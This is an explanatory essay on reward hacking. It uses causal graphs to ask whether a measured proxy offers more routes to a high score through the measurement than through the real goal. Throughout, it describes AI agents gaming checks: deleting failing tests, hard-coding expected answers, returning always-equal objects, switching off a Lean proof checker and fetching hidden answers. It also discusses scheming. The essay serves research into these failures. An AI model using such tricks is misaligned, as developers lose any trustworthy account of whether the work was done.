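# Counting the causes of a measured quantity: routes through the measurement and routes through the goal

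## What a measured quantity depends on besides the goal

People who want an outcome they cannot observe directly usually pick something they can measure and try to raise that instead. Schools work on test scores, sales managers on monthly figures, and developers of AI systems train them to earn a high numerical reward. The number is a decent stand-in as long as it changes because the outcome does. But it also depends on the instrument, the person who records the reading, and the formula that turns readings into a score, and anyone who only needs the number to go up can work on those. AI safety researchers worry about this more than most people, because training is a search for whatever scores well, and nearly everything it scores is a proxy, a measured quantity that developers optimize in place of the goal. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings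 stand in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests stands in for working code.

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code with little supervision, to repair a faulty program. Nobody can try the program on every possible input, so the developer writes ten tests, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its answers with the expected ones. The agent's reward is the share of tests that pass, which is a proxy for the goal of working code. If eight tests pass at the start, the agent can reach 100 percent by repairing the two remaining faults (ten out of ten) or by deleting the two failing tests (eight out of eight), and the developer sees the same score in both cases.

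### The causes of a test score

Several things besides the program help produce that number. The test files hold the inputs and the expected answers. A test runner loads the files, executes the tests and collects the outcomes. A scoring script calculates the share of tests passed and saves it to a log, and a human reads the log and interprets the result. Together these form the measuring channel, which is everything between the goal and the recorded number.

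An agent can often affect much of this channel in the ordinary course of its work. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, notes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, run their tests on a repository (the folder of project files) that the agent controls. In machine-learning engineering, the evaluation script itself may be in the workspace that the agent can change, and *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) examines this arrangement. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, places the human evaluator on the path from an AI system's behaviour to the feedback it gets. An evaluator has to look at the behaviour before judging it, so the behaviour can influence the judgement. For example, a summary that sounds credible but leaves out the key points may still earn a good mark.

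A causal graph puts all this in one picture, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The developer has a simple chain in mind:

agent's edits → code → code works → test results → score → log → reader's verdict

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives the general form of such a plan as intervention → target → measurement. The actual graph has more arrows. They run from the test files and the runner to the test results, from the scoring script to the score, and from the agent's edits to every file the agent may write to. Another arrow runs from the code to the test results without passing through "code works", because a program can return the right answers on ten tested inputs and wrong answers on all the others.

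The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls a variable a parent of another if an arrow runs directly from the first to the second. The parents of the test results are the code, whether the code works, the test files and the runner. A path is a sequence of arrows joined end to end, and a directed path is one whose arrows all point the same way. A variable is an ancestor of another if a directed path leads from the first to the second, so the agent's edits are an ancestor of everything in the graph that the agent can affect, including the reader's verdict. Whether a variable is a parent depends on which other variables the modeller includes, because adding an intermediate step can turn a parent into a more distant ancestor.

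To intervene on a variable is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame directly. The meat cooks but the gas knob doesn't move, because intervening on a variable changes its effects, not its causes. An agent that writes "100%" into the log intervenes on the log in the same way. This replaces the equation "log = score" with "log = 100%", so the reader's verdict changes but the code stays broken. Honest repair is also an intervention, but on the code rather than the log.

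### Routes that miss the goal, with and without tampering

A goal route raises the number through "code works". The agent finds and repairs the fault, and the tests pass because the program now does what it should. A measurement-side route acts on the measuring channel and leaves the program unchanged, as when the agent deletes a failing test or makes the runner report success whatever happens. A task-side shortcut leaves the channel alone but still misses the goal. For example, the agent reads in the test file that an input of 7 should give 49, and writes a program that returns 49 whenever it receives 7. The tests run exactly as the developer wrote them and the log is accurate, but the program is useless.

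*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes two robot experiments that show the difference outside software. In one, researchers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the robot for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. In the other, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. The height measurement in the Lego task was accurate, but height was a poor description of what the researchers wanted. In the grasping task, the robot interfered with the view the evaluator relied on.

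Hard-coding an answer and flipping a block bypass the goal without tampering with the measurement, so more routes bypass the goal than act on the measurement, and evidence about one group is not necessarily evidence about the other. Research on coding agents does not always separate the two. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the score without doing the intended work, which includes altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers and exploiting gaps in the checks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also groups skipping verification steps and inferring answers from metadata with tampering with evaluation functions. A single cheating rate based on such a definition is little guide to how often agents act on the measurement. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has separate entries for tampering with the evaluation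 harness (the software that runs the tests), tampering with the tests and expected outputs, and fitting the code to visible tests. *RewardHackingAgents* separates tampering with the evaluator from leakage of test data into training.

The location of an edit does not determine whether it belongs on the measurement side or the task side. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a trick called the always-equal object, in which the agent's program returns something that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The trick is in the submitted code, where a task-side shortcut would also be, but it belongs on the measurement side because it corrupts the comparison. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a case in which the verifier was isolated and the agent could not write to it. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which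 a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. The agent switched off the kernel check from inside its own proof file, the verifier rebuilt the project as submitted, and the run received full reward.

*BenchShield* also describes a data-matching task in which the agent found the public source of the task online, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Ten tests passed. The agent had not altered any part of the measuring channel, and the matches were correct. This result would satisfy a customer who only wanted the records matched, but it would not tell a researcher whether the agent could match records from the data provided. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found a similar weakness in all four agentic benchmarks on which it reported results, where agents could find reference solutions in leaked version history or through a web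 search. A copied repair may work, so it counts as a shortcut only if the goal includes how the agent arrived at it. Sorting routes into kinds therefore requires stating the goal first.

One run can also contain more than one kind of act. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as reward hacking, including edits in runs where the agent also produced a correct answer. This is reasonable for enforcing a rule against editing tests, but it does not isolate the runs in which the agent tampered with tests instead of doing the work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* is stricter and counts a submission only if it contains a known trick, passes the ordinary evaluator and fails a hardened one. It requires the trick to be present because the hardened evaluator can also reject a program for unrelated reasons.

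### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart is the standard name for the idea that acting on a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms for this collapse. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on the proxy selects for noise along with the goal, so the top scorer among many programs probably had some luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy's usual relationship with the goal no longer holds at very high values of the proxy. Causal Goodhart occurs when a regulator, their term for whoever is trying to achieve the goal, changes the relationship by intervening. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents with their own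 goals cause the collapse.

Causal Goodhart comes in three forms. In the first, the regulator acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skill and scores on two tests then track each other less closely than before. In the second, the regulator sets an intermediate variable on the path from the goal to the proxy. In the coding example, a runner that always reports "pass" is an intermediate variable stuck at one value, so the score carries no information about the code, however well it tracked quality before. In the third, the regulator sets the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades without students learning more.

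A simple model from the same paper shows why a neglected cause can stay harmless for a long time. Suppose the metric follows a normal distribution with mean X + Goal, where X is another cause that the regulator has overlooked. While nobody manipulates X, it only adds noise, and a high metric is still fair evidence of a high goal. Once somebody can set X, raising it by one unit increases the expected metric as much as raising the goal by one unit. Someone who only wants a higher metric then has no reason to prefer the goal, and will raise whichever takes fewer resources or is easier to find.

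In the coding example, the developer is the regulator but the agent intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as adversarial Goodhart and call it a "cobra effect", after a possibly apocryphal story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In their model, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the regulator thought about the system, and changes it. Test files fit this well, because they were constant as long as programmers left them alone, so nobody had to think of them as a cause of the score. The mechanism is still causal Goodhart, but the agent carries it out instead of the regulator.

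The post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* represents the structure as U* → U ← W, where U* is the true objective, U is the proxy and W is any variable that affects U without involving U*. Its candidates for W include the parameters of a reward function, human feedback data and the process that produces the agent's observations. The post treats tampering as intervention on W. It classifies specification gaming under extremal Goodhart, with the example of a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same reward-giving blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This division roughly matches the one between measurement-side routes and task-side shortcuts. The diagram uses the single letter W for all such variables and does not show how many there are.

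### Tampering, gaming and hacking

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating multiple measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving the desired outcome. Its example is a code model that forces its unit tests to pass. When all measurements indicate success, the paper calls the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. A broken program with hard-coded answers can also pass every test, so a fake positive does not by itself prove that anyone interfered with the measurements.

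Reward tampering is an older and broader term. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which includes the implemented reward function, the collection of data that feeds it and any means by which the user updates it. The definition explicitly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) instead classes interference with sensors or data collection as measurement tampering, and changes to the reward function or its calculation as reward tampering. An agent that rewrites the scoring script is therefore reward tampering under both definitions, while one that falsifies the test results before they reach the script is doing so only under the first.

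Papers use the umbrella terms even less consistently. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and treat reward tampering as one part of the problem. Roger and colleagues and Gipiškis and colleagues both classify measurement tampering as a kind of specification gaming. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes reward tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking, whereas *AI Deception* (2025) contrasts the two, reserving "hacking" for the exploitation of flaws that already exist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) groups reward and measurement tampering together as exploitation of the feedback channel. For counting routes, it is convenient to use "reward hacking" for every unintended way to a high score, and "tampering" only for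 those that act on the measuring channel.

### The claim in two parts

Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, remark on "the sheer number of ways" in which an agent can do it. Their remark suggests a more specific claim about measurement, which is that for a typical proxy there are more ways to raise it through the measuring channel than through the goal. The prediction is that an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for actions with a higher proxy value, will therefore tend to take a measurement-side route.

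A long list of exploits does not show that exploits outnumber correct solutions, since there are also many ways to write a correct program. The prediction also depends on which exploits the agent can use and how easy they are. An agent that cannot write to a log cannot use any of the ways to alter it, however many there are. If it can write to the log, one easy exploit may be enough.

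## Causal graphs: what can be counted, and how the answer depends on the description

A weaker version of the claim about measurement can be proved. If the goal causes the proxy, the proxy always has more causes than the goal does. The claim that routes through the measurement outnumber routes through the goal is stronger, and a causal graph alone cannot prove it, because the count depends on how detailed the graph is.

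### Why a proxy has more causes than its goal

Let G be the goal and P the proxy, and suppose that a directed path leads from G to P, as one does from "code works" to the score. Take any ancestor A of G. By definition a directed path leads from A to G, and joining it to the path from G to P gives a directed path from A to P. So A is an ancestor of P as well. Since A could be any ancestor of G, every cause of the goal is also a cause of the proxy. G itself is an ancestor of P too, but it is not its own ancestor, because graphs of this kind contain no loops. If G has n ancestors, the number of ancestors of P is

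n + 1 + k

where the 1 stands for G, and k is the number of variables that affect P without being G or causes of G. Sensors, recorders and scoring scripts all belong to k. Since k cannot be negative, P has at least one more cause than G, and more still if the graph shows any part of the measuring channel.

The proof does not depend on measurement, so the same steps show that customer satisfaction has more causes than working code. It does require the goal to cause the proxy, which is not always the case. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a case in which height causes wind speed. If someone wants wind and uses height as the proxy, the goal has more causes than the proxy. If the proxy and the goal only share a cause, as two test scores may, the argument does not show which has more causes.

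The claim requires k to exceed n, but the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose a graph lists 20 causes of a person's weight, such as diet, exercise and illness, and two further causes of the reading on a bathroom scale, the scale's spring and the floor. The reading has 23 causes, including the weight itself, and the weight has only 20. But 20 of the reading's causes are also causes of the weight, and only the spring and the floor affect the reading by another route.

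### Why counting parents misleads

Counting only direct causes might seem more disciplined, but it is worse. Take the chain

G → sensor → recorder → P

The recorder is the only parent of P, so a count of parents gives one cause on the measurement side and none on the goal side. Leaving out the two middle variables shortens the chain to G → P. The goal is then the only parent, and the count reverses even though the instrument has not changed. Mateusz treats it as routine for a single arrow to replace a chain of intermediate variables, with a function that also takes in whatever else affected them.

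Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, defines the direct effect of X on Y as the effect of intervening on X while holding every other variable in the model fixed. This explains the reversal. Changing the goal cannot change P while the recorder is held fixed. If the model leaves out the recorder, it is no longer among the variables held fixed, so the goal's effect on P becomes direct.

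Ancestry depends less on the description. A variable that affects P through the recorder is still an ancestor of P after the modeller drops the recorder from the graph. But the number of ancestors falls by one, because the recorder is no longer counted.

### The coding example at three levels of detail

Suppose the agent can edit the code, the test files, the runner and the scoring script, but cannot write to the log. The proxy is the score in the log.

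The coarse graph treats the whole channel as one variable. The agent's edits affect the code and the channel. The code affects whether the program works, and the score depends on the code, the channel and whether the program works. The direct arrow from the code to the score represents task-side shortcuts such as hard-coded answers. A second graph divides the channel into test files, runner, test results and scoring script. A third also divides the code, on the assumption that the program has five source files, each of which affects both whether the program works and what the tests return.

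| | Coarse | Channel divided | Channel and code divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of the score | 3: code, code works, channel | 2: test results, scoring script | 2: test results, scoring script |
| Ancestors of "code works" (n) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Further causes of the score (k) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All ancestors of the score (n + 1 + k) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Paths from edits to score through "code works" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
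| Paths through the code that skip "code works" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Paths that start by changing the channel | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Things the agent can edit: code, channel | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 5, 3 |

The coarse graph has equal numbers of measurement-side paths and goal paths. The second graph has three measurement-side paths and one goal path, and the third has three and five. The comparison between k and n flips in the same way. If each of the ten tests is in its own file and the modeller lists those files separately, there are twelve measurement-side paths and five goal paths. If the source files contain fifty functions in total and the modeller lists each function, there are twelve measurement-side paths and fifty goal paths. All of these graphs could describe the same program and the same tests.

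The last row of the table counts files, but an agent has to choose a particular edit, and there are far more possible edits than files. With eight tests passing and two failing, the agent can reach 100 percent in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways by deleting both failing tests and any number of the passing ones, including none, as long as at least one test is left. A correct repair might introduce a new variable, whose name can be any string of one to eight lower-case letters. There are about 217 billion such names, and apart from a few clashes each gives a different text that works equally well. Counted this way, honest repairs far outnumber deletions, but the agent could also add a comment to the test file when it deletes tests, and word that comment in billions of ways. If the modeller instead groups edits by what they achieve, there is one repair and one deletion.

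Anyone who wants a particular ratio can find a description that gives it. Using a ratio to make a prediction would require a further assumption, such as the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to options one has no reason to rank.

### Splitting in series and adding in parallel

Some refinements add a node to the graph without adding a path. Suppose the test results travel to the log over a network connection. Adding the connection to the second graph splits the arrow from the test results to the score into two arrows in series (test results → connection → score). The score gains an ancestor, but there are still five paths from the agent's edits to the score. Adding a second test file does create a path, because the file is in parallel with the rest of the graph, with its own arrow from the edits and its own arrow to the test results.

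Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, make the same distinction for the causes of a particular outcome. In one example, either lightning or a dropped match can start a forest fire. The graph has two paths to the fire, and adding a small brush fire as a step along one of them still leaves two. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the graph includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, it has two paths, and both throws count as causes of the breakage. A better graph also has a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, so a third path runs from Suzy's throw through both hit variables to the breakage, and only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding variables doesn't change which events count as causes unless it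 changes the pattern of paths, but they left the exact conditions for future work.

Counting paths is therefore better than counting parents or ancestors in one respect, because lengthening a chain does not change the number of paths. Splitting a part in series can still add a path, however, if the agent can act on the new part directly. If the agent can intercept the network connection, the graph needs an arrow from the edits to the connection, which gives the measurement side a fourth path.

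Halpern and Hitchcock also propose a test for when a model has enough variables. If a causal verdict stops changing as the modeller adds variables, there is good reason to accept the model at which it settled, but if it keeps alternating, someone could fairly object to any one model in the series. The ratio of measurement-side paths to goal paths fails this test, because dividing one side further can always change which side has more paths.

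### Classifying a route by where the action enters

In the second graph, the test results are one of the four further causes of the score. They also lie on the goal route, since an honest repair can affect the score only through the tests. Likewise, any sensor carries the goal's effect to the number and is also a place where somebody can interfere. Sorting variables into a goal group and a measurement group therefore misplaces some of them, because they belong in both.

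Routes are easier to sort than variables. Sorting a route means finding the first mechanism that the action changes, then following the effect to the score. Repairs and hard-coded answers both change the code first, but only a repair affects the results through "code works". Tampering with the runner changes the channel first. In the Lean case from *BenchShield*, where a proof file switched off the kernel check, an accurate graph needs an arrow from that file to the verifier.

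*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal way to test whether an effect passes through a given variable. It uses a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical inside a hypothetical. In the coding example, this is the score that would result if "code works" responded to the agent's edits while everything else stayed as it would have been without them. A repair raises this score, but hard-coded answers do not.

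When a run mixes routes, the share of the gain that passed through the goal may have no single value. Suppose each failing test reflects one fault, and the agent repairs one fault and deletes the other failing test. The score rises from 80 percent (eight of ten) to 100 percent (nine of nine). If the repair comes first, each step adds 10 points. If the deletion comes first, it adds 8.9 points and the repair adds 11.1.

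Everitt and colleagues also distinguish what would be useful to control from what the agent can control. A variable has positive value of control if setting it could raise the reward. They prove that a graph allows this exactly when a directed path leads from the variable to the reward after observations that an optimal decision can ignore are removed. For the agent to have an instrumental control incentive, a path must run from its decision through the variable to the reward. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, but the system cannot change those opinions, so they have value of control only. The system can influence the opinions the user forms after seeing the posts, so it may have an incentive to do so.

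This matters for counting because permissions change the number of paths without changing the number of ancestors. In the second graph, if the developer makes the test files read-only, the measurement-side paths fall from three to two. If the developer also locks the runner and the scoring script, they fall to zero. The score still has seven ancestors in both cases, and the test files remain one of them. Even the paths show only which incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives.

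### Telling a false reading from a real change

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, put both kinds of intervention into one graph. They want to explain odd data points. A strange pressure reading in a factory, for example, may come from a faulty sensor or from a real change in the process. They give each quantity two variables, a true value X* and a readout X. Normally X* depends on its parents and some noise, and X equals X*. The two kinds of anomaly replace different equations:

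X* = (1 − Z) × f(parents, noise) + Z × O

X = (1 − W) × X* + W × O′

Here Z is 1 when a mechanistic anomaly occurs, W is 1 when a measurement anomaly occurs, and both are otherwise 0. O and O′ are values from outside the system. A mechanistic anomaly changes the quantity itself, and the effect can spread to everything downstream. A measurement anomaly changes only the readout, which has no outgoing arrows, so it affects no other variable.

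This difference in spread distinguishes the two. In a chain A → B → C, a false reading of B fits neither A nor C, whereas a real disturbance of B does not fit A but still fits C. Suhr and colleagues applied their method to 5,000 New York taxi trips, and it flagged a recorded distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that took about 12 seconds and cost $2.50. The other readings were all consistent with a very short trip, so the distance was almost certainly wrong. The method also correctly classed two $52 fares as mechanistic anomalies, since trips to and from JFK airport have a flat fare regardless of distance.

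The proof that the two types of anomaly can be distinguished assumes that the graph and the normal behaviour of the data are known, and that there are no hidden common causes. The simplified theorem also assumes polynomial relationships, Gaussian noise, and replacement values that follow the same Gaussian distribution for both types. Under these assumptions, for almost all parameter values, the data determine how often each type occurs at every variable that affects another variable. For a variable that affects no others, even unlimited data would determine only the combined frequency of the two types. Individual cases can be misclassified even where the frequencies are identifiable.

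A developer who sees only the test score is in that last position. "Code works" has no other visible effect, so a real repair and a tampered test runner can produce the same observation. Crash reports from users would help, because a repair should reduce them and tampering should not.

Suhr and colleagues make two assumptions that fit AI training badly. First, they model anomalies as rare and independent events, but an optimizer may search for anomalies and combine several. Second, they assume that recorded values do not feed back into the system, but in training the recorded reward changes the agent, which then produces the next program.

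Counting interventions in this model gives the opposite of the claim. If a quantity has n ancestors among the true values, one measurement intervention can change its readout, compared with n + 1 mechanistic interventions, one on the quantity itself and one on each ancestor. But this result follows from modelling each readout as having no internal parts. If the readout were divided into a sensor, a recorder and a display, there would be three measurement interventions.

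### Whether better variables give a better count

Halpern and Hitchcock write that nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables. But once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations between them are true, because the equations describe what would happen under interventions. In *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper, Halpern and Judea Pearl also call the choice of model ultimately subjective, but they expect good guidelines to be possible. If guidelines left only one acceptable graph, the count of its routes would not be arbitrary.

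Much of the debate about such guidelines concerns the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, which explains causation in terms of what would change under interventions. Several guidelines do exclude bad graphs, including the rule that variables should not be logically related. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a model with separate variables for Martha saying "hello" and Martha saying "hello" loudly, since no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it. Under this rule, a modeller cannot pad the list of causes by counting "the failing tests are gone" and "test 7 is gone" separately if test 7 is one of the failing tests. The rule also means that "code" and "code works" are separate variables only if "code works" refers to what happens when the program runs, which also depends on the compiler and the hardware.

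A variable can also be too coarse. Dong discusses total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Setting total cholesterol to a medium level in a trial is ambiguous, because different mixtures of LDL and HDL give the same total but affect the heart differently. The single "measuring channel" variable has the same defect. Deleting both failing tests raises the score to 100 percent and deleting one raises it to about 89 percent, so "interfere with the channel" covers several interventions with different effects. This is a good reason to reject the coarse graph, but it doesn't help us choose between the two finer ones.

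Proportionality seems more promising. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald follows Woodward in treating it as a requirement that changes in the cause variable correspond to changes in the effect variable. This excludes differences that don't change the effect, including those between the billions of variable names. But if the score is the only effect in the model, it also excludes the difference between repairing the program and deleting the failing tests, because both give 100 percent.

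Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a stuck door suggests a remedy. To explain whether the door opens, a model needs only two values, a solid push or no solid push. If any push also sets off an alarm, the model needs a third value for an ordinary push. Similarly, a model that includes both the score and "code works" as effects has to distinguish at least three kinds of edit: those that do not raise the score, those that raise it by repairing the program, and those that raise it without a repair. This description is principled, and it gives a tie, with one way to raise the score through the goal and one way around it.

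However, few philosophers would insist on that description. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that Woodward's account does not effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either cannot favor high-level explanations or favors them too much. Experiments may not settle the choice either, since *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) reports a two-variable example by Frederick Eberhardt in which it can remain open even if interventions are available.

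*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a more drastic example. X₁ affects Y₁, and Y₂ affects X₂. A modeller looks only at X, the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y, the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ will conclude that X causes Y, and someone who can change only Y₂ will conclude the reverse. So even the direction of an arrow between averages can depend on which actions are available.

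Dong doubts that a general recipe for choosing variables exists, and regards the choice as a practical matter that depends on the study. A count that depends on a purpose need not be arbitrary. A developer deciding what to lock can reasonably list every file with its own write permission, which in the third graph gives five source files and three parts of the channel. This list is useful for that decision but is a poor forecast of what the agent will do, because merging the five source files into one changes the ratio from 5:3 to 1:3 and the agent can still write exactly the same program.

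Whether any route around the goal exists depends less on the description than the number of routes does. Suppose a coarse graph has separate variables for the edits, "code works" and the score, and every path from the edits to the score goes through "code works". If the graph omits no arrows, splitting its other variables cannot create a path that avoids "code works". Finding such a path in a coarse graph is less conclusive, because merging variables can create a false one. For example, the agent may be able to edit the comments in a test file but not the expected answers. A graph with a single "test file" variable would then show a path from the edits to the score through the test file, even though the agent cannot change the score that way.

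The condition about missing arrows is hard to meet in practice. In the Lean case, a graph based on file permissions would have had no arrow from the agent's edits to the isolated verifier.

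## From a larger number to a higher probability

Suppose a developer uses a chosen description to list nine ways to tamper with the tests and one way to repair the program. An agent that picked one of these routes at random, with equal probability, would tamper nine times out of ten. Real agents try some routes before others, drop those that look like too much effort, and keep those that score well. Predicting how often an agent will tamper from these counts therefore requires further assumptions about how it searches and how much effort each route takes.

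### The argument from larger action spaces

The best argument for taking the number seriously is scale. A model that only returns a function has few ways to affect its score, while an agent with a command line, network access and several hours to work can change files, start processes and contact other machines. It can also combine each new tool with the ones it already has. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) quotes a warning from J. Lin, who used to lead the Qwen language model team, that better tools "enlarge the attack surface".

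The agent needs only one open route around the goal, so the developer has to close them all. Suppose the developer has a 99 percent chance of closing each route, independent of the others. With 100 routes, the chance of closing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 routes, it is about 0.004 percent. Training searches for whatever scores well, and developers put more computing power into that search every year, so this year's model may find exploits that were too obscure for last year's. If so, patching exploits one at a time will eventually stop working.

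This argument supports the prediction that a strong enough search will find some exploit. The prediction doesn't depend on the number of honest routes, because adding more ways to write a correct program would not remove any exploit. Whether the agent then prefers the exploit to honest work is a separate question.

Wang and Huang prove a related result about the qualities that an evaluator fails to check. In their model, an agent with T tools produces work with at least

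T + α × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality. There is one for each tool (did the agent use it correctly?) and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the share of pairs that do. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions that the evaluator covers falls towards zero. For example, let α be 1 and let the evaluator cover five dimensions per tool. With ten tools it covers 50 of 55 dimensions, and with a hundred it covers 500 of 5,050, about 10 percent. An agent with limited effort tends to neglect the rest.

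This result also depends on the description, because the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality. Wang and Huang concede this, but reply that their results hold as long as the evaluator does not cover every dimension. That condition is enough for their basic result about neglected qualities, but the result about tools also requires the number of dimensions to grow with the square of T. Wang and Huang also argue that a single end-to-end score would not help, because it covers only one dimension. This seems wrong, since one score can depend on every quality at once, as a company's profit does. An agent that neglects an unchecked quality has taken a task-side shortcut, which is not tampering.

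Experimental support for the argument from scale is mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between visible and hidden test results widened on larger programs and that extra search did not reliably close it. However, they also found that stronger models had smaller gaps.

### The principle of indifference

The standard objection to arguments from number comes from a debate about AI goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses one such argument, which concerns schemers, systems that behave well in training only because this serves some hidden aim. Very many aims would lead a system to scheme, but behaving well for the intended reasons requires a fairly specific motivation. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn high reward and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

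Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. According to the parody, training should nearly always produce a neural network that has merely memorized its training data, because such networks outnumber those that have learned a general rule. Memorizing networks can do almost anything on new inputs, while a network that has learned a general rule must do something fairly specific. In the paper's example, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 2.75 × 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions give the right answer on all 992. The trained network generalized, even though the share of these functions that also get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

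Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set, and obtained networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did little better than chance on a test. Ordinary training on the same problem reached 98.5 percent on the test, even though many of the bad networks lay close to the path that training took.

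Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference. In their view, the example of a die does not justify that principle, because manufacturers make dice so that each face comes up equally often. One of the problems they cite is a paradox named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a chord of the circle at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

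- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. If one point is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side when the other lands on the arc between the two opposite corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
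- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats equal lengths or areas as equally probable, and each is a reasonable way to draw a chord at random. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

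### From goals to routes

The objection applies to claims about which goals training gives an AI system. A route is something an agent does, often after it has acquired its goals, so only part of the objection applies to claims about routes.

Bertrand's lesson applies here too. In the most detailed graph of the coding example, an agent would start on the measurement side with probability 3/8 if it chose at random among the eight things it could edit, but with probability 1/2 if it chose at random between repair and deletion. We can't attribute either probability to the agent until someone shows that it chooses that way.

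The lesson of the addition network applies only in part. Memorizing and generalizing networks fit the training problems equally well, so which one results depends on the bias of the training method, not on the training data. Repairs and deletions likewise both produce a score of 100 percent, so the score does not distinguish between them. In the addition case, the bias towards general rules helped because the general rule that fits the data is addition. But "edit whichever test fails" is also a short, general rule, and it works on new tasks wherever the agent can write to the tests. Evidence that networks learn general rules is therefore not evidence that they learn to repair programs. A reviewer of the post who accepts its main point about generalization similarly cautions that the simplest generalization need not be the one people want.

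We are also much less ignorant about routes than about goals. Nobody can inspect the goals of a system that does not exist yet, but developers can record which edits an agent attempts, in what order, how many resources they use and how often they succeed. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion for saving the principle of indifference, which is to apply it only to variables that explain the others. They reject the suggestion, but it is useful here. An agent's training, habits and budget explain why it made an edit, so any assumption of equal probability should apply to those factors rather than to the label "measurement-side".

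### Weighting routes by how a search finds them

Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope defend a modified kind of counting, in which each possibility has a weight that reflects how readily training or search arrives at it. For routes, let w be the average probability that the search settles on any one route of a given kind. Then

odds of a measurement-side route = (Nm / Ng) × (wm / wg)

where Nm and Ng are the numbers of measurement-side and goal routes. With nine against one, the agent is as likely to repair as to tamper if its search favours the repair nine to one over the average tampering route.

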